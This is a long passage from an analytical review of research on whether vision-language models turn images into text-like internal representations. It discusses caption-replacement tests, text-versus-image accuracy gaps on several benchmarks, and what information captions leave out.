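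Yoo and colleagues also compared the names with an equal number of the discarded video vectors from the same objects. The names did better by at least 0.5 points on WorldSense and 1.0 on Daily-Omni. That would fit the idea that a few video vectors show only part of what a word conveys directly. But WorldSense had only 799 questions in this evaluation, so half a point is about four answers.

These benchmarks depend less on the video than the amount of discarded material suggests. In the most extreme setting, the method kept at most about 6% of the video vectors, along with the sound and the object names, and accuracy on Daily-Omni was still 51.3%. Most of the questions the model answers correctly after a 59% reduction are probably ones it would still get right if no words replaced the discarded material.

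The captions, which are the closest match to caption replacement, lowered accuracy by 2.9 points on WorldSense and 2.6 points on Daily-Omni compared with using no text. A large VLM wrote one or two sentences for every pair of frames, and the researchers inserted the embeddings of all the words in order. They suggest the likely cause is that long captions break up the alternation of video and sound that the model learned in training.

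When the researchers kept only the objects that both the caption and the detector had identified, accuracy was 47.9% and 58.1%. This was about the same as with the detector's names, so the caption's information was evidently not what lowered accuracy. A low score after inserting a full caption may reflect the unfamiliar form of the input, even if the caption contains everything needed to answer the question.

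Inserted words can also override what remains of the video. In one clip with three snowmobiles, the detector found only one and labeled it a car. The model then counted one snowmobile, although it had counted three from the full video. Discarding some of the video's vectors may have contributed to the error.

### Overwriting every image position

At least two experiments have overwritten every image position at once, but with activations computed from images. In one, Nikankin and colleagues used back-patching, which inserts activations from a later layer (or a few neighboring ones) of a previous run with the same image at an earlier point in the network. Activations at image positions become more similar to those for an equivalent text as they pass through the layers, so the researchers reasoned that inserting the later versions earlier would leave more layers to process them.

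Accuracy on the image versions of the five tasks rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, closing about 32% of the gap with the text versions. The gains varied greatly. Pixtral-12B improved by 17.8 points at judging whether a scene was happy, sad or neutral, while Qwen2-VL-7B improved by 0.3 points at recalling facts about people and landmarks. On 3,000 questions from VQAv2, the three models gained between 3.2 and 4.6 points. These figures come from the best of many layer combinations, so they are probably somewhat too high.

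Back-patching also gives the image activations more processing, which could help even if their similarity to text didn't matter. As a control, the team back-patched the text versions of the tasks, whose activations are text-like from the start. The gain was smaller than for images in roughly 79% of cases. The main exception was factual recall, where the control did better more than half the time in two of the three models.

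This control has a weakness, because the models had less room to improve on text. Qwen2-VL-7B already solved 99.2% of the written arithmetic problems, so back-patching could raise its accuracy by at most 0.8 points, compared with 32.4 points for the image version. We would therefore expect a smaller gain on text even if extra processing were the whole explanation. Repeating the procedure on images lowered accuracy in all but one combination of model and task, so extra processing doesn't keep helping indefinitely. The researchers attribute the decline to activations becoming increasingly unlike those the model normally processes.

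In the other experiment, with the blue and yellow bananas, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues copied the activations at all image positions from one photo's run into another's. Their setup could fully test text-derived activations if the activations came from a caption instead and were converted to fill the image positions. Because full captions gave poor results in Qwen2.5-Omni, a failure would be hard to interpret unless the same conversion had already worked for something simpler, such as changing the color of a single object.

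## Why do some models answer better from text than from an image?

If a VLM miscounts the cups in a photo but answers correctly from "Three white cups stand on a wooden table", the photo and the sentence must have led to different internal states. If the model turned every photo into the internal equivalent of a good caption and worked from that, it should be as accurate with photos as with good captions.

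That leaves two explanations, both consistent with a gap in accuracy. The model may not use a text-like intermediate representation for this question at all, or it may form one that is worse than the written caption, such as the equivalent of "several cups".

To tell them apart, a researcher can have the model write down what is in the image and then answer from its own description, without the image. If the description is wrong, poor perception could explain the gap. If it is right, and accuracy rises to the level of the original text, the model could extract the content but didn't use it as it would use text. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) calls this a reasoning-access gap and defines it by

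accuracy from extracted text ≈ accuracy from original text > accuracy from the image

The test isn't conclusive, because a model that writes a description can attend to the image again for every word. That description may be better than any representation the model forms internally when it has to answer immediately.

The image and the text also have to contain the same information, which ordinary captions don't guarantee.

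### Questions turned into pictures

The simplest way to match the content is to print a text question as an image. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reading, Not Thinking* with several benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The table gives percent accuracy on GSM8K. "Typed instruction" means the problem was in the image but the instruction was text. "Own transcription" means the model transcribed the image, then solved the problem from the transcription in a separate run.

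| Model | Text | Image only | Image and typed instruction | Own transcription |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 30.7 | 39.6 | 94.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0 | 42.5 | 49.5 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1 | 94.9 | 4.5 | 96.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.2 | 94.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 85.1 | 68.2 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8 | 8.1 | 4.9 | 55.1 |

Qwen3-VL-8B lost 63 points with images but regained all of them when given its own transcriptions, so it could read the problems. Its answers were much shorter with images, averaging 32 characters instead of 618, and it mostly gave a number without working it out. The evidence is even clearer for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which did as well with images as with text when the instruction was in the image. When the instruction was moved out, it got almost every answer wrong. Misreading can't explain that 90-point loss, because the problem was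 still in the image.

The transcription scores should be read with some caution. Pixtral did far better from its own transcription than from the original text, although a transcription can't contain more information than the original. Something else about the second run, probably the prompt, must have changed how the model answered.

Sun and colleagues then tried to restore the missing work. They collected Qwen3-VL-8B's correct solutions to problems it had received as text, paired each with an image of the problem, and trained the language model on these pairs while keeping the encoder frozen. Accuracy with images rose from 30.7% to 92.7%. Training instead on solutions to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, cut the GSM8K gap from 62.9 points to 8.6, so most of the improvement didn't require practice on images of math problems. Because the encoder was frozen, its vectors must already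 have contained the content of the problems.

This result rules out only a strict version of the text-like claim. If an image of a problem led to exactly the same states as typed text, the later layers would process both identically, and the answers would be equally long. The states must therefore differ in some way that marks the input as an image. But that difference could be a small component common to all image vectors, which triggers the short answers that VLMs often learn to give about pictures. The rest of the state could still be text-like.

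The researchers also sorted 4,195 errors by type. Calculation errors made up 16.7% of the errors with images and 11.1% with text, while the shares of factual and reasoning errors hardly changed. They conclude that images don't impair the model's knowledge or logic. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because there were more errors overall with images, so a similar share still means more factual and reasoning errors.

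Perception matters in some conditions. Changing the font moved accuracy by up to 47 points, and handwriting was the worst. But on questions about scientific papers, most models did better with images of the original pages than with the text (77.3% against 51.9% for GPT-5.2). Sun and colleagues suggest this is because the pages resemble documents the models trained on.

*VISTA-Bench* (2026), which also prints text as images, found gaps between text and image input ranging from 0.3 points for MiMo-VL-7B-RL to 31 points for NEO-9B-SFT. Ovis2.5-9B lost 1.0 point on perception questions, 9.4 on reasoning and 15.7 on knowledge. An inability to read the questions probably wouldn't produce such uneven losses.

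*Do Vision-Language Models Truly Perform Vision Reasoning?* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents the same math problems as text, as an image, and as both together. *A Failure of Imagination* (Singh, He and Linzen, 2026) reports that the Qwen models in that study did best with text alone. A model given both could have matched its text-only score by ignoring the image, so the image apparently interfered.

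### Pictures in place of single words

*TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) uses pictures of things rather than pictures of printed questions, which are an unusual kind of image. It takes questions from MMLU and replaces words such as "cards", "aces" and "gas tank" with generated images, leaving the rest of each question as text. The benchmark has 1,516 questions with an average of 4.6 images each.

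The questions were selected with a small caption replacement test. A question was kept only if Gemini-2.0-Flash answered it correctly from the text, incorrectly with the chosen words deleted, and correctly again when captions replaced the images. Captions are therefore enough to answer the selected questions, at least for that model.

All 42 VLMs they evaluated did worse with the images. The loss ranged from 4.2 points for Gemini-3-Flash to 47.4 for InternVL2-8B, with an average of 19.6. Two controls narrow down the cause. Adding blank white images to the original text changed accuracy by at most one point, so the longer input wasn't the problem. The other control replaced each word with a picture of the printed word:

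| Model | Text | Pictures of the words | Pictures of the things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4% | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0% | 97.6% | 90.3% |
| InternVL3-78B | 94.3% | 87.3% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 70.7% | 69.0% | 52.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 71.0% | 31.5% | 30.1% |

For most models, nearly all of the loss came from having to recognize the thing in the image rather than read its name. LLaVA-OneVision-7B lost almost as much when the image showed the printed name, so it may have trouble with any image in the middle of a sentence.

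These results suggest that the models form a worse internal description of the image rather than none at all. For example, a model might represent a picture of four aces as something closer to "playing cards", losing the detail the question depends on. People misidentify some of the images too. Two annotators picked the right concept from four options 92.0% and 89.2% of the time. If each image had an independent 90% chance of being identified, all 4.6 images would be identified only about 62% of the time. This estimate exaggerates the problem, because the surrounding text helps and the annotators' errors were concentrated in specialized subjects, but ambiguous pictures probably explain some of the gap between text and images.

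The way questions were selected may also widen the gap. Selection required correct answers from text twice and never from images, so it favored questions that are easy to answer from text. Rebuilding the benchmark with GPT-5-mini as the filter left the ranking of nine models unchanged, but that filter has the same bias. A more informative check would have each VLM name the images and then answer with those names in the text. If accuracy recovered, the model had identified the images correctly but hadn't made full use of them.

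Short answers don't seem to be the main cause of the gap. Prompting models to reason step by step widened it by about 3 points for Qwen3-VL-4B and narrowed it by about as much for the 8B version. Models trained to reason at length had smaller gaps, averaging 10.1 points compared with 25.5 for the others. They may use the extra steps to put the pictures into words, but they are also stronger models in general, which could explain the difference.

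### Images that contradict what the model expects

*Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares how six small VLMs answer from images and from single sentences. Its benchmark has 3,049 images that contradict common knowledge, such as the Eiffel Tower in a desert, each paired with a sentence stating the same fact. The models got every question twice, once with an instruction to consider only the image (or the sentence) and once with an instruction to ignore it. A model scored only if it preferred the right one of two possible answers both times, so choosing at random would give 25%.

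| Category | Image | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Color | 32.8% | 49.1% |
| Place and time | 20.8% | 50.0% |
| Size | about 17% | about 28% |
| Count | 2.8% | 60.4% |
| Weight | 0.5% | 29.2% |
| Average | 14.7% | 43.4% |

(The figures for size follow from the averages, if all five categories count equally.)

Scores near zero mean that the models nearly always favored the same answer regardless of the instruction. In counting, this was usually the answer they would favor without an image. Almost all of the difference between images and sentences came from the instruction to use the evidence, which the models followed 73.9% of the time with a sentence and 45.7% with an image. When told to ignore the evidence, they did so about equally often, 69.5% of the time with a sentence and 68.9% with an image.

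Li and colleagues acknowledge that the sentences had a large advantage. Given an image of a balance scale, the model must work out that the pencil is heavier than the basketball, but the sentence states this directly, like a caption that already contains the answer. The model also had to answer immediately, without written reasoning, so a low score with images might only show that drawing the conclusion is difficult.

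A further experiment makes missing information an unlikely explanation. The team trained an image generator to redraw ordinary photos from the final-layer activations at a VLM's image positions, then gave it activations from pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs. When people counted the legs in the redrawn pictures, the number was still wrong in 93% to 98% of cases, yet the three VLMs tested answered almost none of the corresponding questions correctly.

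The generator had never trained on five-legged animals, so the information about the extra leg must have come from the activations. But the generator can draw five legs from the position of each leg, without a representation of the number five. The activations might contain a layout from which the model could count the legs, but no state like the one it would have after reading "five legs". In that case, the model would have the information but lack a text-like intermediate. A direct test would check whether the word "five" can be read from the same activations, and whether editing that representation changes the model's answer.

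### Knowing the name but not the fact

Researchers can also match the content by asking about well-known people and places, after first checking that the model recognizes them. In *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) used celebrities, landmarks, paintings and logos. They asked questions such as "Who is the spouse of the subject of this image?" only about subjects the model had named correctly. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 27.6% of questions correctly from the image and 45.3% from the name. Qwen2-VL answered 43.3% correctly from the image and 47.6% from the name.

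When asked to name the spouse or parent of the person in a picture, the models often named the pictured person instead. The name had evidently reached the answer position without the requested fact. Cohen and colleagues suspected that the models recognize the subject too late to recall the fact. *Too Late to Recall* later tested this explanation.

Their own check gives this explanation mixed support. They kept the activations at the image positions fixed from an early layer until layer 20 and noted which subjects the model could still identify. If late recognition causes the gap between accuracy with names and accuracy with images, the gap should be smaller for these subjects. In two versions of LLaVA-MORE-8B, it was slightly larger, at 18.2 points against 15.4 for the other subjects in one version and 18.3 against 17.0 in the other. However, the models were also more accurate on these subjects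 when given their names, and accuracy with images was a slightly higher share of that accuracy than for the other subjects (59% against 55%, and 56% against 50%). Early recognition may therefore help slightly, but most of the gap remains.

Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, tested seven VLMs with stricter filters on the questions. They kept a question only if the model identified the subject, answered correctly when given both the image and the name, and failed when given neither. On the remaining questions, average accuracy was 84.7% from the name and 42.1% from the image. The filters somewhat favor the name, because they keep answers that were correct by luck with the name and remove questions that the model could guess from the wording used with images.

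Such effects are too small to explain the results with handwritten digits. The models solved 98.7% of problems like "5 + 17", but only 31.3% when the question referred to "the digit in the image" instead of giving the 5. They could identify the digit and do the sum separately, but often failed to do both in one step. If the image had produced the same internal state as the typed digit early enough, the models should have been able to do the sum easily.

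Ashok and colleagues also compared LLaVA's activations at the last position with and without the name in the question. The two were more similar when the model answered correctly from the image. Two runs with the same answer should end up similar anyway, because late activations largely determine the answer, and the run with the name always led to the right one. The similarity therefore may not mean that success depends on reaching a state like the one the name produces.

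One remedy is for the model to name the subject first and then answer from the name. Ashok and colleagues object to relying on this because it takes extra tokens and a description of a crowded photo may leave out the one object that matters. Models also tend to favor the text when it disagrees with the image, and language models learn some things, such as spatial relations, poorly from text. These are good reasons not to treat description as a complete fix, but they don't make it less useful as a test. If a model answers correctly only after writing the name, it already had the information needed to produce that name but didn't use it in the same way before.

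### When the image is easier

Models sometimes answer better from an image than from text. Singh and colleagues generated short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums line by line, with the lines in random order. A model had to count each kind of shape from either the program or the finished drawing. The program fully determines the drawing, but its coordinates are hard to work with. The Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral models did much better with the drawing.

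Two inputs with the same content can leave the model with very different amounts of work, so a gap in accuracy in either direction may reflect the difficulty of the format. The models' higher accuracy with the drawing does show that they didn't turn it into a list of coordinates and count from that, but they could still have turned it into something like "one rectangle and one trapezium".

Singh and colleagues designed the experiment to test whether a VLM forms image-like states when it reads text, the reverse of the text-like claim. They compared each VLM with the text-only model it was built from. If training on images had taught the VLM to picture the shapes, it should have done better than the text-only model on the programs. It did about as well, with or without worked examples and written reasoning. Simple classifiers trained to find the number of shapes from the activations also did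 about equally well for both models.

They then trained a copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, given only the program, to bring its activations at the last position in every layer closer to those of the original model given the drawing. Neither model received the counting question during training. The copy then counted shapes from programs better than the original did, even for drawings with up to eight shapes, although it had trained on at most four. So training can make activations computed from text more like those computed from an image, and the model can use them to count, but ordinary training on images doesn't seem to have this effect. However, the copy had also trained on thousands of these programs, which the original hadn't, and this may explain some of the gain. Training another copy on the same programs with activations from mismatched drawings would show how much of the gain came from the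 drawings.

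## What does an image carry that a caption leaves out?

A math problem printed as an image has the same content as the typed version, but a photo and its caption rarely match this closely. "Three white cups stand on a wooden table" omits the chip in one handle, the grain of the wood and the exact outline of each cup. The captioner could have mentioned the chip in a few words, but describing the grain well enough for someone to redraw it would take pages. If a vision-language model's activations contain the outlines but the model never uses them to answer questions, omitting the outlines from the caption won't change any of its answers.

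These losses affect a caption replacement test differently. A better caption can restore the answer if the original omitted something easy to include, but no ordinary caption can restore a detail that takes pages to describe. If the model has a detail from the image but doesn't use it, its answers stay the same when the caption omits that detail, so the test doesn't reveal the loss.

### Details the caption could have included

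*CaptionQA* gives an idea of how much ordinary captions omit. Yang and colleagues collected 657 images and 33,027 multiple-choice questions, about 50 per image, so the questions cover much of what an application might need to know. The images are everyday photos, documents, pages from online shops, and scenes a robot might have to act in. For each of the four domains, the team listed the kinds of information that matter, such as color, containment or the presence of table headers, and had language models write questions about each kind. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then answered every question from the image. If they disagreed with each other or with the intended answer, a person corrected or removed the question.

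Most answers take only a few words. One question is whether the canopy over a scooter is open or closed. A caption could have answered it with "the canopy is open", but none of the captions from 24 models led the reader to the right answer.

The table shows how far accuracy fell, in percentage points, when a text-only model answered from a VLM's captions, compared with the VLM answering from the images.

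| Captions written by | Everyday photos | Documents | Shop pages | Robot scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.3 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 4.9 | 17.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.4 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 29.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 34.1 | 28.7 | 25.0 | 41.8 |

These gaps seem to come from captions written for the plain prompt "Describe this image in detail." Adding GPT-5's losses back to its accuracy on those captions gives between 96% and 99% in each domain, which fits the nearly 98% it scored overall from the images. The other three prompts give totals that are either much too low or above 100% in some domains.

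Replacing the image with a caption also changes the reader, so some of the loss may come from the reader's own mistakes. The option "Cannot answer from the caption" helps separate those mistakes from omissions in the caption. With Claude's captions of robot scenes, the reader answered 57.1% of the questions correctly. The published scores imply that it declined to answer about a third and got only about 9% wrong, so most of the loss came from captions that didn't contain the answer. With GPT-5's captions, it declined about 9% and got about 7% wrong. Better captions evidently omit less, so false statements and misreadings make up a larger share of the remaining loss.

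Captions leave out some kinds of information much more often than others. Averaged over the 24 models, again with the plain prompt, captions scored about 88% on the type of scene, 75% on color and size, 55% on texture and material, and 45% on distances. These scores include the partial credit for declining, worth 30% on a four-option question, so 45% is very low. The researchers don't report scores from images for each kind of question. Some of the captioners may judge distances badly even from the photo, in which case the low score isn't entirely due to using captions.

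Asking for a detailed description instead of a very short one helped most with the structure of documents and the text on shop pages, where scores rose by 41% to 56%. For robot scenes, scores rose by 6% to 34%. A likely reason for the small gains is that even a very short caption usually mentions what someone is doing, which leaves little room for improvement. Yang and colleagues instead conclude that longer captions still lack information about the activity and the task. That is less likely, because questions about activity and task averaged 82.5%, one of the highest scores in that domain.

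*Read Before You Use* has stronger evidence that words would have been enough. Its 245 cases come from the stored memories of AI agents, which contain text, screenshots, game scenes and photos. A judge model replaced the images with the dataset's reference captions and kept a case only if the memory still contained everything needed to answer the question. So for every case, a sufficient caption of ordinary length existed. But the captions that models wrote without seeing the question were sufficient in only 60% to 70% of these cases. In most of the rest, they preserved some of the necessary information.

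In the loading-spinner example, GPT-4o-mini used its few sentences to describe the wallpaper, several application names, and the time and date, which might all have been relevant to another question. The crossed-out dates on the whiteboard mattered only because the question asked what showed that the plan was still changing.

The choice of caption determined whether captions seemed better or worse than images. Qwen3-VL-4B answered 53.9% of the questions correctly from the original images, 75.6% from the reference captions and 48.6% from captions it wrote itself. The reference captions had an advantage because the researchers kept only questions answerable from those captions. This also excluded any question whose answer would take too many words to put in a caption.

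### Details that would take too many words

In principle, text can describe any image completely, for example by listing the color of every pixel. For a photo of 336 by 336 pixels, the list would have 112,896 entries. In practice, the important questions are how long a description must be to include the information needed to answer a question about the image, and whether a model can write that description correctly.

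Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grid2Matrix*, use a task in which the necessary length is known exactly. A VLM gets an image of a grid of colored squares and a key that assigns a number to each color, and it has to write out the whole grid as numbers. A grid with N rows and N columns takes N² numbers. If each of C colors is equally likely in every square, the grid contains

N² log₂ C bits

of information, so no clever summary can shorten the list much. With three colors, a 32-by-32 grid contains about 1,623 bits and takes 1,024 numbers, about three times as many as there are words in the average detailed description in *CaptionQA*.

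The table gives the percentage of grids that two models transcribed perfectly and the percentage of individual squares they got right. Random guessing would get about 33% of the squares right.

| Grid | Numbers to write | GPT-5-mini, whole grids | GPT-5-mini, squares | Gemini-3-Flash, whole grids | Gemini-3-Flash, squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 36 | 97.3 | 99.9 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| 9 × 9 | 81 | 0.0 | 65.6 | 97.3 | 100.0 |
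| 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.0 | 41.5 | 69.7 | 99.2 |
| 20 × 20 | 400 | 0.0 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 87.8 |
| 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 38.5 |

GPT-5-mini failed to transcribe 81 numbers, so a model can fail at transcription well before the text becomes too long to use. (It got 0% of squares right on the largest grid, which is worse than guessing, so it probably didn't produce a complete grid.) Newer models may manage larger grids, but the length of the text will still grow with the square of the grid's width.

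Caption length is mainly a problem when the captioner hasn't been given the question. If the question is about the color of one square in a grid, a captioner given the question can answer in one word, but one without it has to describe the entire grid or risk leaving out the right square. The same applies to the grain of a table or the layout of a crowded shelf.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the image encoder loses information about the grid. They trained a small network to predict the colors from the encoder's output, and it got every square right on 32-by-32 grids for both Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. Neither VLM could transcribe even a 9-by-9 grid without errors. But the network was given the encoder's vectors before they were merged and projected, so the result doesn't show how much of the grid reached the language model. A 32-by-32 grid is also an easy size for these encoders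 because each square fills exactly one patch. When four squares shared a patch, the network got only 55% of the squares right for Qwen and 69% for InternVL. If the encoder loses a detail, the language model can't get it from the image, so a caption that omits it is at no disadvantage in this test.

Spatial layouts may seem equally hard to put into words. *Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses a benchmark called MindCube, which gives a model several photos of one scene from different sides. The model might have to say what is to the left of a white jar from the fourth viewpoint, even if that object isn't visible in the fourth photo. The researchers also replaced each photo with either a brief caption or a detailed one focused on spatial relations.

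| Model | Brief captions | Detailed captions | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 34.2% | 35.9% | 47.1% |
| RoboBrain-8B | 33.9% | 35.6% | 41.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 27.0% | 28.8% | 32.3% |

Random guessing scores about 32% on the full benchmark, so Qwen's score had little room to fall when captions replaced the images. LLaVA's result is more informative because the model scored about 15 points above guessing with the images but only about 4 points above it with the detailed captions.

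Despite this drop, a short text can describe a layout. In another experiment, the team wrote down each scene's layout as a map, with the positions of the objects and cameras on a 10-by-10 grid. The map for the white jar takes about a dozen lines and is enough to determine the answer. The captions probably did badly because each one described a single photo without stating how it related to the others.

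Qwen2.5-VL-3B had trouble using even the correct map. It scored 37.8% with the photos. Its accuracy fell to 32.0% when it got the map and had to answer immediately, and rose to 41.4% when it could reason in writing first. A low score with text may therefore mean that the model can't use the description, even if nothing important is missing from it.

### Details the model has but doesn't use

Exact shapes are a better example of something that is hard to describe. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated squiggles by drawing a smooth curve through a series of random points. An exact description would have to list the points. A VLM described one squiggle as a tangled mass with a "roof-like" structure at the top, which could fit many squiggles.

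The researchers tested whether VLMs can match things that have no name. The model gets two images. One contains a marked item, and the other contains four candidates, of which one corresponds to it. The team compared things with and without names in three settings:

- parts of objects, such as a bicycle's pedal or the unnamed point where the handlebars meet the stem
- shapes, either common ones like stars and circles or squiggles
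- faces, either of celebrities the model could identify or of people who don't exist.

The model answered either directly or after reasoning in writing. The researchers also made a comparison that bypassed its answer. They took the activations at the marked item and at each candidate, and calculated

similarity = sum over the item's activations of the highest similarity to any of the candidate's activations

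A comparison counted as correct if the right candidate had the highest total. The comparison requires no training, so it can succeed only if the activations already distinguish the right candidate from the others. These are the accuracies for Qwen3-VL-8B, in percent. Guessing would get 25%.

| Item to match | Direct answer | Answer after reasoning | Comparison of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object parts with names | 53.8 | 65.3 | 68.6 |
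| Object parts without names | 40.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 |
| Common shapes | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Squiggles | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 |
| Celebrities | 83.9 | 85.2 | 92.8 |
| Unknown faces | 65.7 | 63.8 | 74.1 |

For common shapes, the model used essentially all the information the comparison could detect. For squiggles, its best result was 29 points below the comparison. Writing out its reasoning lowered its accuracy on squiggles by 19 points, presumably because its descriptions were vague or wrong.

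Comparing activations was also harder for the unnamed items, so names can't explain the whole difference in accuracy. Two squiggles resemble each other more than a star resembles a circle. For faces, the gap between the comparison and the model's best answer was nearly the same with and without names (7.6 and 8.4 points), although smaller versions of Qwen3-VL showed a clearer difference. The researchers also report results from the layer where the comparison worked best, which makes the activations look slightly more informative than they would at a layer chosen in advance.

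The logit lens suggests what the model does with items it can name. In Gemma-3-12B, an image position on a star gave "triangle" and "pointed" in the later layers, then "star", and finally "five", perhaps for the star's five points. A position on a squiggle gave "legs". To compare whole items, Shahgir and colleagues collected the top word at each of an item's positions and measured how much two items' sets of words differed:

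distance = 1 − (words in both sets) / (words in either set)

The distance is 1 if two items have no words in common and 0 if their words are identical. It was consistently higher for common shapes and celebrities than for squiggles and unknown faces, so the words would help a model tell the named items apart.

### Invented names

If a model matches things by their names, teaching it names for squiggles should help it match them. The researchers taught two small VLMs a name for each squiggle, using questions such as "What is this shape called?" about single images with at most two shapes. The models never practiced matching shapes across images. There were three sets of names: ordinary objects ("cup", "brick"), people ("John", "Mary") and random strings such as "0QK2Z2". The table gives the percentage of squiggles that each model then matched correctly when answering directly.

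| Names taught | Qwen3-VL-2B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0 | 30.5 |
| Random strings | 62.8 | 65.1 |
| People | 70.2 | 41.0 |
| Ordinary objects | 86.0 | 50.5 |

Every set of names helped both models. When Qwen reasoned in writing after learning the names of objects, it identified both the marked squiggle and candidate D as a stack of bricks, and chose D.

The training also made the comparison of activations more accurate, so the models may have learned to distinguish these particular squiggles better, as well as learning their names. A useful control would be to teach a model the same name for two different squiggles. The model should then confuse the two if it relies on names, but not if it compares their shapes.

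Models can also learn the matching task without names. The team trained the original models on 1,000 examples of the task, and both then matched 98.7% of new squiggles of the same complexity and at least 90% of small and medium-sized mazes, which were not in the training data. The models had no names for these shapes, and in Qwen the words from the logit lens differed less between squiggles than after it had learned the names of objects, even though its accuracy was higher. VLMs can evidently learn to compare shapes directly, but their usual training doesn't seem to teach them to do it well.

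It's less clear whether the same is true of texture. In a related test, the models had to find the painting by the same artist as a given one, which should depend on brushwork, color and composition. After reasoning, Qwen3-VL-8B chose correctly 73.0% of the time when it could identify the painters and 37.2% when it couldn't. Comparing activations instead gave 68.2% for painters it could identify and 51.2% for those it couldn't, and the second figure was only 3.4 points better than the model's direct answers. The activations may not contain much usable information about style, or this simple comparison may miss it.

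### What unused details mean for caption replacement

These experiments are some of the better evidence that VLMs process images in a text-like way, at least for things with names. The names appear in the models' activations, the models are better at matching things that have names, and teaching them new names improves their matching. A caption that identifies the marked shape and candidate C as stars gives the model much the same information it seems to use when it has the image.

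A model's answer can stay the same when a caption replaces an image, even if its visual activations contain information the caption omits. Qwen3-VL-2B matched only 29.0% of squiggles when it had the images, barely more than guessing, but comparing its activations gave the right answer 74.2% of the time. Replacing the images with a caption that called every candidate a tangled line would probably leave the model's score about the same, so a caption replacement test would find almost no loss. After training on the matching task, the model would lose most of its correct answers with that same caption, because it would have started to use the shapes, which the caption never described.

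Additional questions can reveal some details that a model can report but doesn't use. *Read Before You Use* asked Qwen3-VL-4B short questions about each fact needed for the main answer. In about 30% of cases, the model answered all of these correctly but still got the main question wrong. This approach fails with squiggles because the model can't put the shape into words, so researchers have to examine its activations or train it on a new task.

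### How the choice of questions determines the result

In *CaptionQA*, the same captions score 88% on questions about the type of scene and 45% on questions about distances. Whether a researcher concludes that captions are nearly as good as images could therefore depend on which questions they ask. A test with no questions about texture can't show that the captions lost it, however many other questions it includes.

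Written questions also favor details that are easy to put into words. A multiple-choice question about a fabric might offer "smooth" and "rough", and a caption containing one of those words would be enough to answer it, even if the caption left out everything else about the weave. The models that checked *CaptionQA*'s questions could also flag a question as unsuitable for evaluating captions, and a person then corrected or removed it. This keeps the benchmark fair to captioners, but may also remove some questions that would reveal the limits of captions. Shahgir and colleagues avoid the problem by marking the candidates in an image, so neither the question nor the options have to describe them.

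A researcher could also start from the details that captions leave out. They could find two photos that get nearly the same caption, such as two pictures of three white cups on a wooden table, and ask the VLM about something that differs between them. If it answers correctly for both photos, it must be using information from the images that the captions don't contain.

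## What does a preserved answer show about how the model computes?

Suppose a VLM answers "Three" from the photo of the cups and again from a caption, and controls have ruled out guessing, leaked answers and leftover information from the photo. This supports the caption claim, which is that the caption contains enough information to answer the question. Whether it supports anything more depends on how many different computations could have produced both answers.

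### When a caption is sufficient

A caption C is sufficient for a set of questions if, for every question q in the set,

P(answer | image, q) = P(answer | C, q)

where P is the probability that an ideal reader, who makes full use of the evidence, would assign to each possible answer. "Three white cups stand on a wooden table" is sufficient for a set that asks about the number of cups and the material of the table. It stops being sufficient if we add the question of whether any handle is chipped. With the photo, the ideal reader can see the chip. With the caption, the reader has to go by how common chipped cups are, and might put the probability at 5%.

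A test on a real model measures something slightly different, because it uses the model's own probabilities. These can match between the image and the caption even if the caption is insufficient, as they probably would for the squiggles that Qwen3-VL-2B could hardly tell apart. They can also differ when the caption is sufficient, if the model makes poor use of text. The answer can be preserved even when the probabilities differ. If "Three" has a probability of 90% with the photo and 55% with the caption, the model outputs "Three" both times.

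None of these conditions involves the steps between the input and the answer. In *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, Larkin and Simon (1987) call two representations informationally equivalent if each could be constructed from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, any conclusion that is quick and easy to draw from one is also quick and easy to draw from the other. A table of coordinates and a graph of the same points are informationally equivalent, but people can find a maximum or a smooth curve much more easily on the graph.

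A photo and its caption are rarely even informationally equivalent, because the caption usually omits details needed to reconstruct the photo. To be sufficient, the caption only needs to contain enough information to answer the chosen questions.

Computational equivalence also depends on who uses the representation. A chess expert notices an open file (a column of empty squares) at once, while a novice may see only individual empty squares. Waszek (2023), in *Informational equivalence but computational differences?*, concludes that the distinction between informational and computational equivalence applies to representations only when they are considered together with a particular way of using them. So a caption might be computationally equivalent to a photo for one VLM but not for another.

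Larkin and Simon analyzed only representations on paper, and they assumed that people solve a problem without first translating it into another form. The dispute about VLMs is whether they translate a photo into something like words, so even full computational equivalence between a photo and a caption wouldn't settle whether a VLM's representations are text-like.

### Two models with the same answers

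Imagine two models that read captions in the same way, by getting the number from the word "three". They differ only in what they do with a photo:

- The map model marks every image position that shows part of a cup, and its later layers count the separate clumps.
- The word model forms the state it would have after reading "three cups", and its later layers get the number from that state.

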